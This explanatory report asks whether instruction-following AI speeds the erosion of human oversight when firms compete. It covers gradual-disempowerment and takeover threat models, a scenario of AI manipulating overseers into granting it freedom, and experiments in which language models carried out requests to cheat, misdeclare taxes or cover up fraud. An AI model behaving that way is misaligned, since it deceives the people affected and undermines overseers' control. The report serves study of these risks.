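# Does obedient AI speed the loss of human oversight under competition?

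## The argument and the terms it needs

Instruction-following AI, or "obedient AI", reliably does what its user or operator asks, within the law and its developer's rules, without pursuing aims of its own. The person or organisation whose instructions it follows is its *principal*, the term lawyers and economists use for anyone who has an agent. For example, a shipping company is the principal of its booking clerks and of the software that books its cargo.

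Developers have good reasons to want AI of this kind. An old fear about advanced AI is that it will develop goals its makers never intended, seize control to pursue them, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. A system that does only what its principal wants would never do this. Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, gives four attractions: it is the default choice if time is short, it leaves the builders in control, it lets them correct a system that came out slightly wrong, and it lets them order the system to be honest and to help with further safety work. Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, argues that it also spares developers the very hard job of writing down human values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them.

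No developer has yet built a fully obedient AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that frontier companies still lack a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals. Herd points out a problem with the idea of obedience itself: a system bent on finishing its last instruction has a reason to resist a stop command, since stopping would leave the job undone.

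In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak (2025) supposes that developers solve all of this and build AI that follows the words and intent of our instructions and reports faithfully on what it does. Barak, who works at OpenAI, still does not think a good outcome is guaranteed. One way things could go wrong is that people give control away.

They would be giving away *human oversight*, people's real ability to understand, approve, change or stop what a system does. The ability has to be real because a manager who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day may have no say in any of the decisions that carry their name. The most familiar arrangement for oversight is the *human in the loop*, where a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Under *full delegation*, AI decides and acts without human approval of individual decisions. A *supervising firm* keeps the approval step and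 a *delegating firm* has dropped it, though many firms will fall somewhere between. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will face competition from human-AI teams before they face it from AI acting alone, and warns that such teams could win on efficiency even if their output no longer reflects human values.

*Requested delegation* is a transfer of control that the principal asks for, as opposed to one that an AI takes. Obedience protects against an AI taking control, but not against a principal handing it over.

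### Six steps

Two imaginary freight brokers of the same size can illustrate the worry. At both, AI prices every customer request, and someone on the pricing desk approves each quote before it goes out.

1. Human approval costs time and money. The pricing desk draws salaries, and quotes that arrive at night wait until morning.
2. A principal who drops approval gains on rivals. The broker that answers in seconds wins the customers who take the first decent offer.
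3. So each principal has a reason to ask for delegation, including one who would rather that both firms kept their desks.
4. Human staff and slow adoption used to delay such requests. The head of the desk objects, then bargains for an exception on large orders; the lawyers want a trial period; the new software takes a year to connect to the old.
5. Obedient AI carries out the request at once. The owner types an instruction and the approval step is gone by the afternoon.
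6. Supervising rivals copy the change or lose business.

Dropping human approval speeds up a firm more as AI improves. Suppose a piece of work takes *w* days without AI and its approval takes *h* days, and AI does the work *s* times faster. Dropping the approval then multiplies the overall pace by 1 + *sh*/*w*. If the work takes nine days and the approval one, a firm without AI speeds up by only 11% when it drops the approval. If AI does the work ten times faster, dropping the approval more than doubles the pace, and at a hundred times faster it multiplies the pace by twelve. Pistillo and colleagues make this point about AI companies, where human steps become bottlenecks and a company loses more by holding back with each stage it automates. They cite a figure from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input.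 This figure only loosely measures how much approval slows the work, because the waiting includes time when nobody has set the next task, and one person can keep several sessions going at once.

The formula also treats approval only as a delay. If the pricing desk catches one ruinous quote a month, the broker that closes the desk may be worse off. The gain in step 2 is real only where the mistakes people catch would cost less than the time spent on approval, which will differ from trade to trade.

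*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses an economic model to show why firms might do something that leaves all of them worse off, a problem similar to step 3. Several identical firms each choose what share of their workers to replace with AI. A firm that automates keeps all the savings in wages, but its former workers have less to spend, and most of that loss falls on other firms. When every task is equally easy to automate, every firm replaces its entire workforce, although all of them would earn more if all held back. A voluntary pact fails because each firm does better by breaking it. The model is about jobs, and the harm comes from lost customer spending, so it illustrates the logic of step 3 but doesn't measure it. Armed forces face similar pressure even without a market. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that, from a national security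 perspective, failing to adopt a superior AI system may look irresponsible.

Step 4 depends on *friction*, which is anything that slows a change an organisation's leaders want, including refusal, bargaining, retraining, integration work and approvals. Some friction is a duty. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often expect subordinates to question or even override illegal or unethical orders, such as a command to harm civilians. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to whole governments. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers and police can refuse orders, so even an autocrat is limited by what some part of the population will tolerate. According to the paper, AI systems under successful control do not build independent power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of conviction. Friction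 includes corruption, turf wars and inertia as well as conscience, so a principal who wants to remove it does not always have bad motives.

The easiest step to accept is that obedient AI will comply, at least with ordinary requests. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) describes most AI built for teamwork as rigidly obedient, even where obeying is counterproductive or unsafe, and proposes that AI teammates should sometimes be able to disobey. Chatbots do refuse some requests, because developers train them to turn down harmful ones. But an instruction to stop sending quotes to the pricing desk for review breaks no law and looks like routine administration, so an AI that follows its developer's rules perfectly would have no grounds to refuse.

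However, obedience can remove only the friction that comes from people who could say "no" or "not yet". If the broker's obstacle was a year of work connecting old software to new, a compliant AI does not by itself shorten that work.

### Losing to a rival and copying one

The last step covers two processes. In *selection by exit*, a practice spreads because organisations without it shrink, fail or are defeated. In *selection by imitation*, it spreads because organisations copy rivals that seem to gain from it.

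*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses web browsers to show that selection works outside biology, and they illustrate both exit and imitation. Microsoft's Internet Explorer is an example of exit. It grew slow and failed on more and more websites, people stopped using it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft itself survived, and it imitated a rival by building its new browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

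Exit requires an actual disadvantage, while imitation requires only that managers believe there is one, and they can be wrong or follow a fashion. Many firms dropping human approval would therefore fit the six steps without showing that any firm had lost customers by keeping it. Imitation is also easier to undo, because a firm that copied a mistake still exists and can reverse it.

### Two claims that people run together

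The erosion claim is that competition erodes human oversight. The speed claim, the subject of this report, is that AI obedience makes the erosion faster. The erosion claim requires only that human approval is a burden, that dropping it gives a competitive advantage, and that rivals respond. All of that could be true even if AI objected and delayed, as long as it eventually complied. The speed claim adds that human reluctance used to slow the process and that obedient AI removes that reluctance.

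Evidence that competition erodes human oversight is easily mistaken for evidence that obedient AI speeds the erosion. Suppose a bank stops reviewing small loans by hand and its competitors follow within months. That supports the erosion claim, but it is weak evidence about obedience unless someone can show that loan officers would have slowed the change and that the AI's compliance removed that resistance. Cheaper computing or better predictions could also explain the change. A clean comparison would hold competition and technology fixed and vary only how readily the workforce, human or artificial, complies.

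The speed at which oversight is lost matters because delay may change the outcome. Delay gives a regulator time to write a common rule, or rivals time to find out that the early movers were making expensive mistakes. Obedience makes delegation easier to begin, but also easier to reverse, because an AI that drops the approval step when its principal asks will also restore it on request. This holds only while the firm still employs people who know enough to approve anything.

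### Where the idea comes from

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the worry its best-known early form in a March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells the story of a "production web". In the story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job, and companies that do not automate their decisions begin to fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other ever faster, until their own boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. In the end the companies use up resources that humans need to live.

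Critch tells the story three times with the details changed. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, some countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies, and stricter countries must follow or lose significance. The outcome barely changes. Critch argues that competitive pressure drives the process whichever company or country takes each step, so fixing one AI system or one company may not stop it. It is unclear how obedient the AI in the story is. Critch gives the companies' software opaque objectives left over from training, and critics have disputed whether AI that was truly aligned with its owners would let the process go so far.

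Hendrycks, writing for the Center for AI Safety, describes the same pressure in Darwinian terms. Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between generations, and different rates of spread, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, overseers check AI output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies remove the checks for efficiency, and those that keep them lose out to those that don't. Much of this is delegation that people request. But Hendrycks's larger thesis is that selection will favour selfish AI, including systems that manipulate their overseers into granting them more freedom. An obedient system would not do this, so only part of the scenario applies to obedient AI.

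In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues used the term *gradual disempowerment* for a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI seizing power. They predict that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against companies willing to cede substantial control to AI, and might become uncompetitive. They expect the same of states that rely on people for defence or regulation, and add that this loss of influence can happen even if every AI system follows its instructions correctly. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the AIs need not be misaligned, disobey, misunderstand or collude, because those who refuse to let AI act on its own lose to those who allow it.

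The passage predicts this disadvantage but does not quantify it. All three works also argue mainly for the erosion claim. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the speed claim when they describe soldiers and officials who can refuse, but their point is that AI would remove this check on power. Only particular cases can show how much time such refusals have gained.

### Five questions for any case

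A case of delegation, whether in a stock market or an army, is relevant to the speed claim only to the extent that we can answer these questions about it.

1. *Who asked for the delegation, and what did they gain?* If nobody asked, the AI took control, and the problem is disobedience. If the principal gained nothing, there was little for rivals to fear or copy.
2. *What friction had people supplied?* Someone must have been refusing, bargaining or stalling, or at least have been able to. Where staff had always waved such changes through, there was no brake to remove.
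3. *Did obedience remove it?* Lower prices, better software or a change in the law can also end a delay, and so can a manager who dismisses the objectors.
4. *Did supervising rivals lose?* They may have shrunk or failed, or copied the change because they believed they would. They may also have kept their approval step and done perfectly well.
5. *What check, if any, did someone restore?* After an expensive error a firm may bring its reviewers back, or a regulator, an insurer or a large customer may insist on it. The new check may also take another form, such as a spending limit or an automatic halt, which leaves people able to stop the system though they no longer approve each decision.

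## Two rival teams, one of which insists on staying in charge

In an online discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a commenter who sided with the paper proposed a thought experiment. Two rival teams, A and B, each consist of people and an AI that does what they ask. People start out in charge of both teams, and whichever team has more power after a week survives. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B ask their AI to do the same while making sure they stay in charge. The commenter predicts that A will survive, but that its people will no longer be in charge.

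Both AIs in this story are obedient. A's people lose control because of what they asked for, so this is requested delegation, even if they didn't realise what they were requesting.

Part of the prediction follows from logic. B's AI chooses from a shorter list of plans, because it must discard any that might remove people from control. Every plan open to B is also open to A, so B can at best tie. But we can't deduce how far behind B would fall. If the most powerful plan leaves people in charge, the condition doesn't put B at a disadvantage. The prediction also depends on the weaker team failing, whereas in many markets the second-largest firm does quite well.

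### Does staying in charge cost much?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt challenged both points. Greenblatt saw no reason why only one team should survive, and asked how much power B would lose relative to A and whether the loss would happen once or continue. Greenblatt also suggested a better instruction for B's people, who could ask the AI to make *them* as powerful as possible instead of asking for a powerful team and adding a condition.

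In Greenblatt's version, the rivals are two AI companies at the start of a period of very fast AI progress, and governments do not intervene. Company A only wants the AI systems descended from its own to have power. Company B wants its people to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

Suppose the companies have solved alignment, so that each AI reliably pursues what its company wants. B's AI can then gather power in the same ways as A's. The only difference is that it has to let people decide what its resources are eventually for, and use a tiny fraction of them to keep people alive. So even if the winner takes everything, B wins almost half the time.

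If alignment is still unsolved, B does worse. Greenblatt supposes that B spends an extra month on safety work, which has a 50% chance of success. B must now have started more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six, and the safety work must succeed. The overall chance is 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six, a third of what it was. Greenblatt accepts this loss but blames it on misaligned AI and the people at A who never cared about keeping control, and wouldn't call the result gradual disempowerment.

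Greenblatt also argues that shareholders and board members will vote to keep their power, so people can stay in charge without any agreement between rivals. The commenter replied that competition also selects who makes the decisions. Leaders who refuse an arrangement because it would eventually disempower everyone will struggle to keep their positions. Those who last will put their immediate survival first and feel powerful even as they hand over more and more decisions. The commenter added that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, it will be suicidal for an organisation to spend hours or weeks on a real one.

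Greenblatt doesn't dispute the point about meetings. Greenblatt thinks it is fine to hand decisions to AI, and that what matters is who gets to spend the profits. The two of them therefore mean different things by "in charge". Greenblatt's successful team may have given up approval and much of its understanding of the system, and kept only the power to redirect or stop it. For example, the owner of a freight broker closes the pricing desk and lets AI run the company, but still collects the profits and can shut it down. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt could therefore accept most of the argument that competition erodes approval.

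*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes on the paper, takes this position openly. It argues that an owner can compete by letting AI make as much money as possible with no oversight, so competition gives nobody a reason to let the AI keep the money. It adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that failing to hand control to truly aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

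Even if owners keep control, most people are not owners. Another commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the rest, and the other employs ten AI workers. Investors would choose the second, which could then cut its prices until the first went bankrupt. Greenblatt didn't deny that everyone might soon be out of work, and claimed only that some people could stay in control and cheaply support the others. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world GDP today, and it would cost a smaller share of a much larger economy. The commenter answered that people need far more than food to live as comfortably as they do now. The commenter also described a version of the two-team problem between countries, in which one that pays for this comfort might lose to one that spends everything on power.

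The best reply to Greenblatt concerns *assurance*, meaning evidence good enough to justify trusting an AI. B requires that its people be *sure* to stay in charge. The commenter who proposed the two teams expects high-quality assurance to be extremely costly, even for a perfectly aligned AI, because trusting the AI without it would be irresponsible. B does this testing, while A checks briefly and goes ahead. If the AI is in fact aligned, A gains an advantage by taking a reckless risk.

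Greenblatt thinks the main disagreement is whether B takes this loss only once or keeps taking it indefinitely. A single loss of 10% leaves B with 90% of A's resources from then on, while a loss of 10% every year leaves B with 35% after ten years. Greenblatt expects a single loss, because AI that is trying to keep people in power would help to align the systems that replace it. The commenter expects each new system to need fresh proof. Neither offers evidence about the actual losses.

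The commenter also describes how an obedient and honest AI could still lead people astray. The AI might tell its principal that it can build a successor that has only a 90% chance of being aligned, but will win the competition if it is. The AI asks whether to go ahead, and the principal, afraid of losing, says yes. After five such choices, the chance that every successor was aligned is down to 59%. A human engineer might have refused to build the successor, and the claim that obedient AI speeds the loss of oversight is about losing refusals of that kind.

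### Would honest advice prevent it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* emphasizes that a good AI adviser could warn its principals when they are about to make a terrible mistake. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If developers have solved alignment, those people can have truthful, extremely capable assistants who warn them that they are about to lose everything. They will want to avoid that, and they can coordinate more easily because there are few of them and AI can help them negotiate. The essay guesses that disempowerment of *all* humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power in a few people, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

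Honest advice helps a principal who has the facts wrong. If the broker's owner believes the pricing desk catches nothing, when in fact it catches a ruinous quote every month, an honest AI can prevent an expensive error. Advice helps less when the principal already knows the danger and has a reason to go ahead. A commenter in the same discussion pointed to AI developers, who keep building systems they call dangerous because otherwise somebody else would. The commenter also cited climate change, where detailed scientific reports have not produced action on the scale of the problem.

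People may also choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the most convincing case against its own view by imagining a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. Customers prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks. Some companies sell truthful AI to people who still want it, but others dispute that it is any more truthful and take its warnings as an attack on their status. The cautious minority launches fewer AI companies and its share of wealth shrinks. This scenario depends on AI that flatters and manipulates its users or pursues its own aims, so it doesn't show that obedient AI would have the same result.

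A different proposal relies on *corrigible* AI, which lets its users correct it or switch it off. One commenter argued that corrigibility, at least in a demanding sense, would solve gradual disempowerment. A corrigible AI in this sense would work as an extension of its user, like prosthetic legs, whereas an independent agent is more like bearers who carry the user in a chair. Users of corrigible AI would become more capable themselves, and there would be no separate agent for them to lose power to.

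Greenblatt agreed, but noted that the paper takes the opposite view. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, confirmed this. Even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve important *collective action problems*, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Duvenaud was not certain, and thought the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

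Duvenaud gives the example of small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make binding threats first, or states with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated deal for fear it would ruin them later. In a second example, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and some have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. Other people in the city care about growth. The representatives can't always earn as much as people with no monkeys to look after, so they lose influence, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest.

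The monkey example assumes that representing someone is a lasting handicap, which Greenblatt denies. The diplomats are a better example, because they can fail even if representing someone is no handicap. Corrigibility determines who controls each AI, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between users. Two states can still have an arms race even if each one's AI does exactly what its government wants.

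Duvenaud has conceded a good deal to Greenblatt, calling the objection an obvious one that the paper did not directly address and allowing that AI aligned with its designers' intentions might be enough. Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. We might be fine if coordination is easy, but otherwise we might lose oversight even though we see it coming.

Present-day AI agents can do badly as a group even when each has a better choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 AI agents choose a route. When the researchers added one sentence warning the agents that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged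 80 minutes and the people 44. The agents may have failed because they were built on the same model and made the same mistake. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so a smarter agent would have switched. In a true collective action problem, better reasoning doesn't help in this way, because each party is already making its best choice.

### When delegating is the best choice for each and bad for both

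The two freight brokers show how such a problem can arise. Each decides whether to keep human approval of its quotes. The table gives invented yearly profits, with Broker 1's profit first in each pair.

| | Broker 2 supervises | Broker 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Broker 1 supervises** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **Broker 1 delegates** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If Broker 2 supervises, Broker 1 earns 13 by delegating and 10 by supervising. If Broker 2 delegates, Broker 1 earns 8 by delegating and 6 by supervising. Delegating therefore *dominates* supervising, meaning that it earns Broker 1 more whatever Broker 2 does, and the same holds for Broker 2. The game is a *prisoner's dilemma* because both brokers delegate and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had supervised.

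An honest AI adviser would not change this result, because it would show each owner the table and correctly advise them to delegate. It could help only by finding a way for the brokers to bind each other.

Now suppose that joint delegation pays 12 each instead of 8, perhaps because AI prices freight better than people do. Delegating still dominates, since 13 beats 10 and 12 beats 6. But both brokers now end up better off than when they supervised, so there is no dilemma. In both cases, an observer would see one broker drop approval and the other follow. So an industry may give up human approval without its firms being trapped. To tell whether they were, we would need to know if they would prefer that everyone went back. The table also includes only the brokers' profits, and customers or the public may lose from a change that suits both firms.

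Competition also rarely ends after one round. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation, because each can punish the other for breaking it. Suppose each broker supervises as long as the other does, and delegates permanently once the other has delegated. A broker that breaks the arrangement earns 13 once and 8 in every later round, while one that keeps it earns 10 every round. If a broker values profit in the next round at *d* times profit now, it will keep the arrangement when *d* is at least (13 − 10)/(13 − 8), or 0.6.

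A round here lasts as long as it takes a rival to notice the change and respond. If that takes a month, most firms would easily meet the condition. Obedient AI could help, because a broker whose software can drop the approval step in an afternoon can retaliate the same day, leaving its rival little time to profit from breaking the arrangement. But the broker has to notice the change, and a company can officially keep its approval step while its staff approve everything without checking, so its rivals may never find out. The injured firm must also survive long enough to retaliate, so repetition does not help in the original thought experiment, where the weaker team is gone after a week.

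Enforcing a rule through retaliation gets harder with more firms, because retaliating against a rule-breaker also hurts every firm that kept the rule. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of mixed groups in which a small fraction of participants who always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation among the rest. The benefit depends on how strongly selection favours whoever is currently earning more. A few firms that never give up supervision might therefore steady an industry where competition is mild, but they might go bankrupt where it is fierce.

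### How checking dies out among users

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, derives the same kind of table from individual users' choices. The paper is theoretical and has no data on real users. Its users range from people who challenge AI output and adopt a conclusion only once they have worked out the reasons themselves to people who accept the output with little or no checking. They move between these habits depending on how much they trust the AI, what errors they notice and how much effort checking takes.

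Someone who mainly wants to get a lot done will tend to stop checking the output, because it is fluent and mostly right. They then notice fewer errors, so they have less reason to start checking again. Hila also describes people who care about understanding, who may delegate more as their trust grows and pull back when they find mistakes, and cautious people, who may settle into checking only what matters most.

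Each of these choices can be sensible for the person who makes it. Hila then compares responsible use, which includes checking where needed, with delegating to maximize output. Users do best by delegating while others check, next best when everyone checks, worse when everyone delegates, and worst when they check alone. This is the same order as the brokers' payoffs of 13, 10, 8 and 6. Hila assumes this order rather than deriving it, so the paper shows what follows if users face a prisoner's dilemma, but not how often they do.

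What follows is "delegation lock-in". Once most people delegate, those who would rather check are at a disadvantage and give up checking too. Hila writes the value of joining the majority as

*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

where *n* is the number of users who have adopted the practice, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the benefit of doing things the same way as each additional user. Beyond some level of adoption, *P* falls, because undetected errors spread and people lose the skill to catch them. But *rn* keeps growing. Joining can therefore remain worthwhile for each person while the quality of everyone's work declines.

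Hila doesn't think lock-in is inevitable or necessarily permanent. It may break down once errors are so common that nobody can tell good products from bad. A lasting minority of careful users may prevent it, and so may institutions that impose standards.

The first of the paper's two proposed remedies is open discussion. People who only watch their colleagues see others getting ahead by delegating and copy them, but Hila argues that when people talk about what counts as acceptable use, they take on commitments to each other. This is more plausible in a small team than between competing firms. Rival firms could make a voluntary pact, but each would gain by breaking it, as *The AI Layoff Trap* describes.

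The second remedy is rules, such as mandatory disclosure, records of where a piece of work came from, audits and penalties. In the brokers' case, a fine of more than 3 for delegating would be enough. With a fine of 4, delegating earns 9 against a supervising rival, while supervising earns 10. Against a delegating rival, delegating earns 4 and supervising earns 6, so supervising is the better choice whatever the rival does. The fine works only if an inspector can tell real approval from a manager just clicking a button.

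Obedience plays little part in Hila's account. Users stop checking AI output because it looks trustworthy and checking is tedious, and no reluctant employee tries to stop them. The paper supports the claim that competition can erode oversight, but it doesn't show that obedient AI speeds this up.

### How much time could obedience save?

The two-team story and the brokers' table don't show speed either, because in both, anyone who decides to delegate succeeds at once. The model below adds the possibility that the attempt fails. It is an illustration built for this text, with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real industry.

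Let *x* be the share of firms that delegate, weighted by size. Delegating firms grow faster than supervising firms by *s* a year (this *s* has nothing to do with the speed of AI work in the earlier formula). Supervising firms try to switch to delegation at a yearly rate *m*, and staff or software carry out a share *q* of those attempts. The share of delegating firms then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)(*sx* + *mq*)

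The part with *s* represents selection by exit, as delegating firms take business from the others. On its own, it is the replicator equation, a standard tool for studying how behaviour spreads in a population. Han and colleagues recommend this equation for mixed populations of people and AI, and list the spread of delegation to AI among the open research questions. The part with *mq* represents firms that switch, either to imitate a rival or for their own reasons. Obedience enters only through *q*, which is low when staff block or stall most requests and near 1 when AI carries out almost all of them.

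When *m* = 0.3, an average supervising firm needs about 11 years to get its change through if *q* = 0.3, but only 3.5 years if *q* = 0.95. The next table shows how many years the whole industry takes to go from 10% delegation to 90%.

| Growth advantage of delegating firms | No attempt succeeds (*q* = 0) | Reluctant staff (*q* = 0.3) | Obedient AI (*q* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | never | 24.4 | 7.7 |
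| Moderate (*s* = 0.2) | 22.0 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Very large (*s* = 1) | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

When delegating firms have a moderate growth advantage, replacing reluctant staff with obedient AI halves the time it takes to lose human oversight, from 10.7 years to 5.4. When the advantage is very large, obedience shortens the time by less than a year, because supervising firms are disappearing whether or not their staff object. Obedience has the largest effect, nearly 17 years, when delegating firms have no advantage and managers simply want to delegate. Stronger evidence that supervising firms are being driven out of business is therefore a reason to expect a smaller effect from obedience.

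Obedience also matters little if few managers ask. With *s* = 0.2 and a tenth as many attempts (*m* = 0.03), the times are 19.5 years with reluctant staff and 16 years with obedient AI.

Suppose instead that oversight is profitable because people catch expensive mistakes, so delegating firms grow more *slowly* by 0.4 a year. If nobody switches back, delegation no longer spreads to the whole industry. Its share levels off when firms dropping approval add as much to it as slower growth takes away, which happens at 22.5% with reluctant staff and 71% with obedient AI. Obedience therefore changes the outcome as well as the speed, and it leaves most of the industry delegating even though this slows growth.

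But this result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody switches back. Suppose delegating firms try to restore approval at a yearly rate of 0.6, and the same share *q* of these attempts succeeds. Delegation then settles at about 15% with reluctant staff and 25% with obedient AI. Most of the difference disappears because obedience also speeds up the return to oversight, as long as the firms still employ people who can do the approving.

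The real value of *s* probably differs between industries, and evidence from companies suggests that its sign varies too. The values of *q* are also placeholders for what experiments on refusal measure. Both would change over time. Fewer AI mistakes would raise *s*, and a public disaster may lower it. Managers are likely to try harder once they see rivals delegating, so *m* should grow with *x*, and the spread would start slowly and then accelerate. Real firms also delegate some decisions and keep others, and regulators can step in at any point.

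In the model, *q* reflects every obstacle, including technical ones that obedience doesn't remove. If technical obstacles alone stop half of all attempts, perfectly obedient AI can raise *q* only to 0.5. At that value and *s* = 0.2, the industry would take 8.2 years to reach 90%, compared with 5.4 years at *q* = 0.95.

The model also treats refusals as random. Experienced staff may object most to the changes that would do the most damage and let harmless ones through. Obedient AI would then remove the most useful objections along with the rest, and firms that delegate would be worse off on average than in the model. But staff may mainly resist changes that threaten their jobs, whatever the effect on customers, in which case the firm loses little when the objections stop.

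## Experiments on whether people and machines refuse a request

Psychologists have long measured how often people refuse an instruction, and they can now give the same instruction to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) did this with requests to cheat in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to a summary of the same title by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

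Most of the experiments used a standard test of honesty in which participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each one, earning a cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are tiny, but behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling outside the laboratory.

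When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. Others handed the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they had to instruct it. Some wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as reporting a six whenever a three came up, and about 75% stayed honest. Others picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, and about 50% chose the honest set. A third group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15% turned it all the way to accuracy. The results were almost the same when people could choose whether to delegate.

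The dial let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. People can also request delegation without spelling it out. For example, the owner of a freight brokerage who tells an AI to get quotes out faster may end up with no pricing desk, without ever having ordered anyone to close it.

### Who carries out the instruction?

In the next experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English, one for a human agent and one for a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they didn't ask the language model for significantly more than the human agent. The researchers then gave the instructions to another 975 people, who acted as agents, and to OpenAI's GPT-4.

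People and GPT-4 both followed nearly all the instructions to be honest. When the principal wanted ten sixes reported, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and people in 42%. Half of the time, the human agents reported every roll truthfully. This could cost them money, because Köbis and colleagues picked one of each agent's four instructions at random and paid five cents for each report that matched what the principal wanted. The gap remained when people received the instructions written for machines and GPT-4 received those written for people.

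The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax-reporting task. Principals earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. Human agents could earn up to a dollar for declaring what the principal wanted. When the principal wanted to declare nothing, GPT-4 complied in 61% of cases and human agents in 26%.

But people and GPT-4 refused outright equally often, each declaring the full income 35% of the time. People declared part of the income in 39% of cases, and GPT-4 in 4%. Some of these people may have complied only in part because they disliked the order, while others may have misjudged what the principal wanted. If many did so out of dislike, counting only outright refusals understates people's reluctance to obey.

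Other models behaved much like GPT-4. In the die-roll task, Meta's Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%. All of them also complied more than half the time in the tax task, though less often than in the die-roll task.

In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A supplier whose AI often refuses could lose customers to competitors in this way, even if no customer ever asks it to cheat.

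### Telling the machine not to

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether an added sentence would stop the models from cheating. They tried a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They put each sentence either at the end of the user's message or in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it.

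The flat ban worked best, but only at the end of the user's message. There it cut the odds of compliance to 0.8% of their previous level in the die-roll task and to 6% in the tax task. After a reduction to 0.8%, a model that had complied 98% of the time (odds of 49 to 1) would still comply about 28% of the time. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating regardless of which sentence the researchers added or where they put it. The three other models mostly kept cheating unless the flat ban was in the user's message. In the tax task, milder wording in that position was also enough for every model except Llama.

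The researchers acknowledge that a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a sentence forbidding it. The ban also works through obedience, since the model drops one instruction to follow a stronger one. The ban can restrain a principal only if someone else writes it and the principal can't delete it.

Bans may also be less reliable in longer tasks. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports tests of AI agents in simulated businesses, where they could send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. Instructions from the deploying companies to follow European AI and data protection law did not ensure that the agents complied.

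### Have newer models become less compliant?

The models in the *Nature* paper date from 2023 and 2024. The later tests described here use other tasks and don't compare the models with people, so they can't show whether the gap has closed. They do show large differences between models.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) told 16 models to protect a company's profits and then instructed them to help cover up fraud and violent crime. Twelve models followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the trials, and seven did so systematically. OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2 resisted, as did Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

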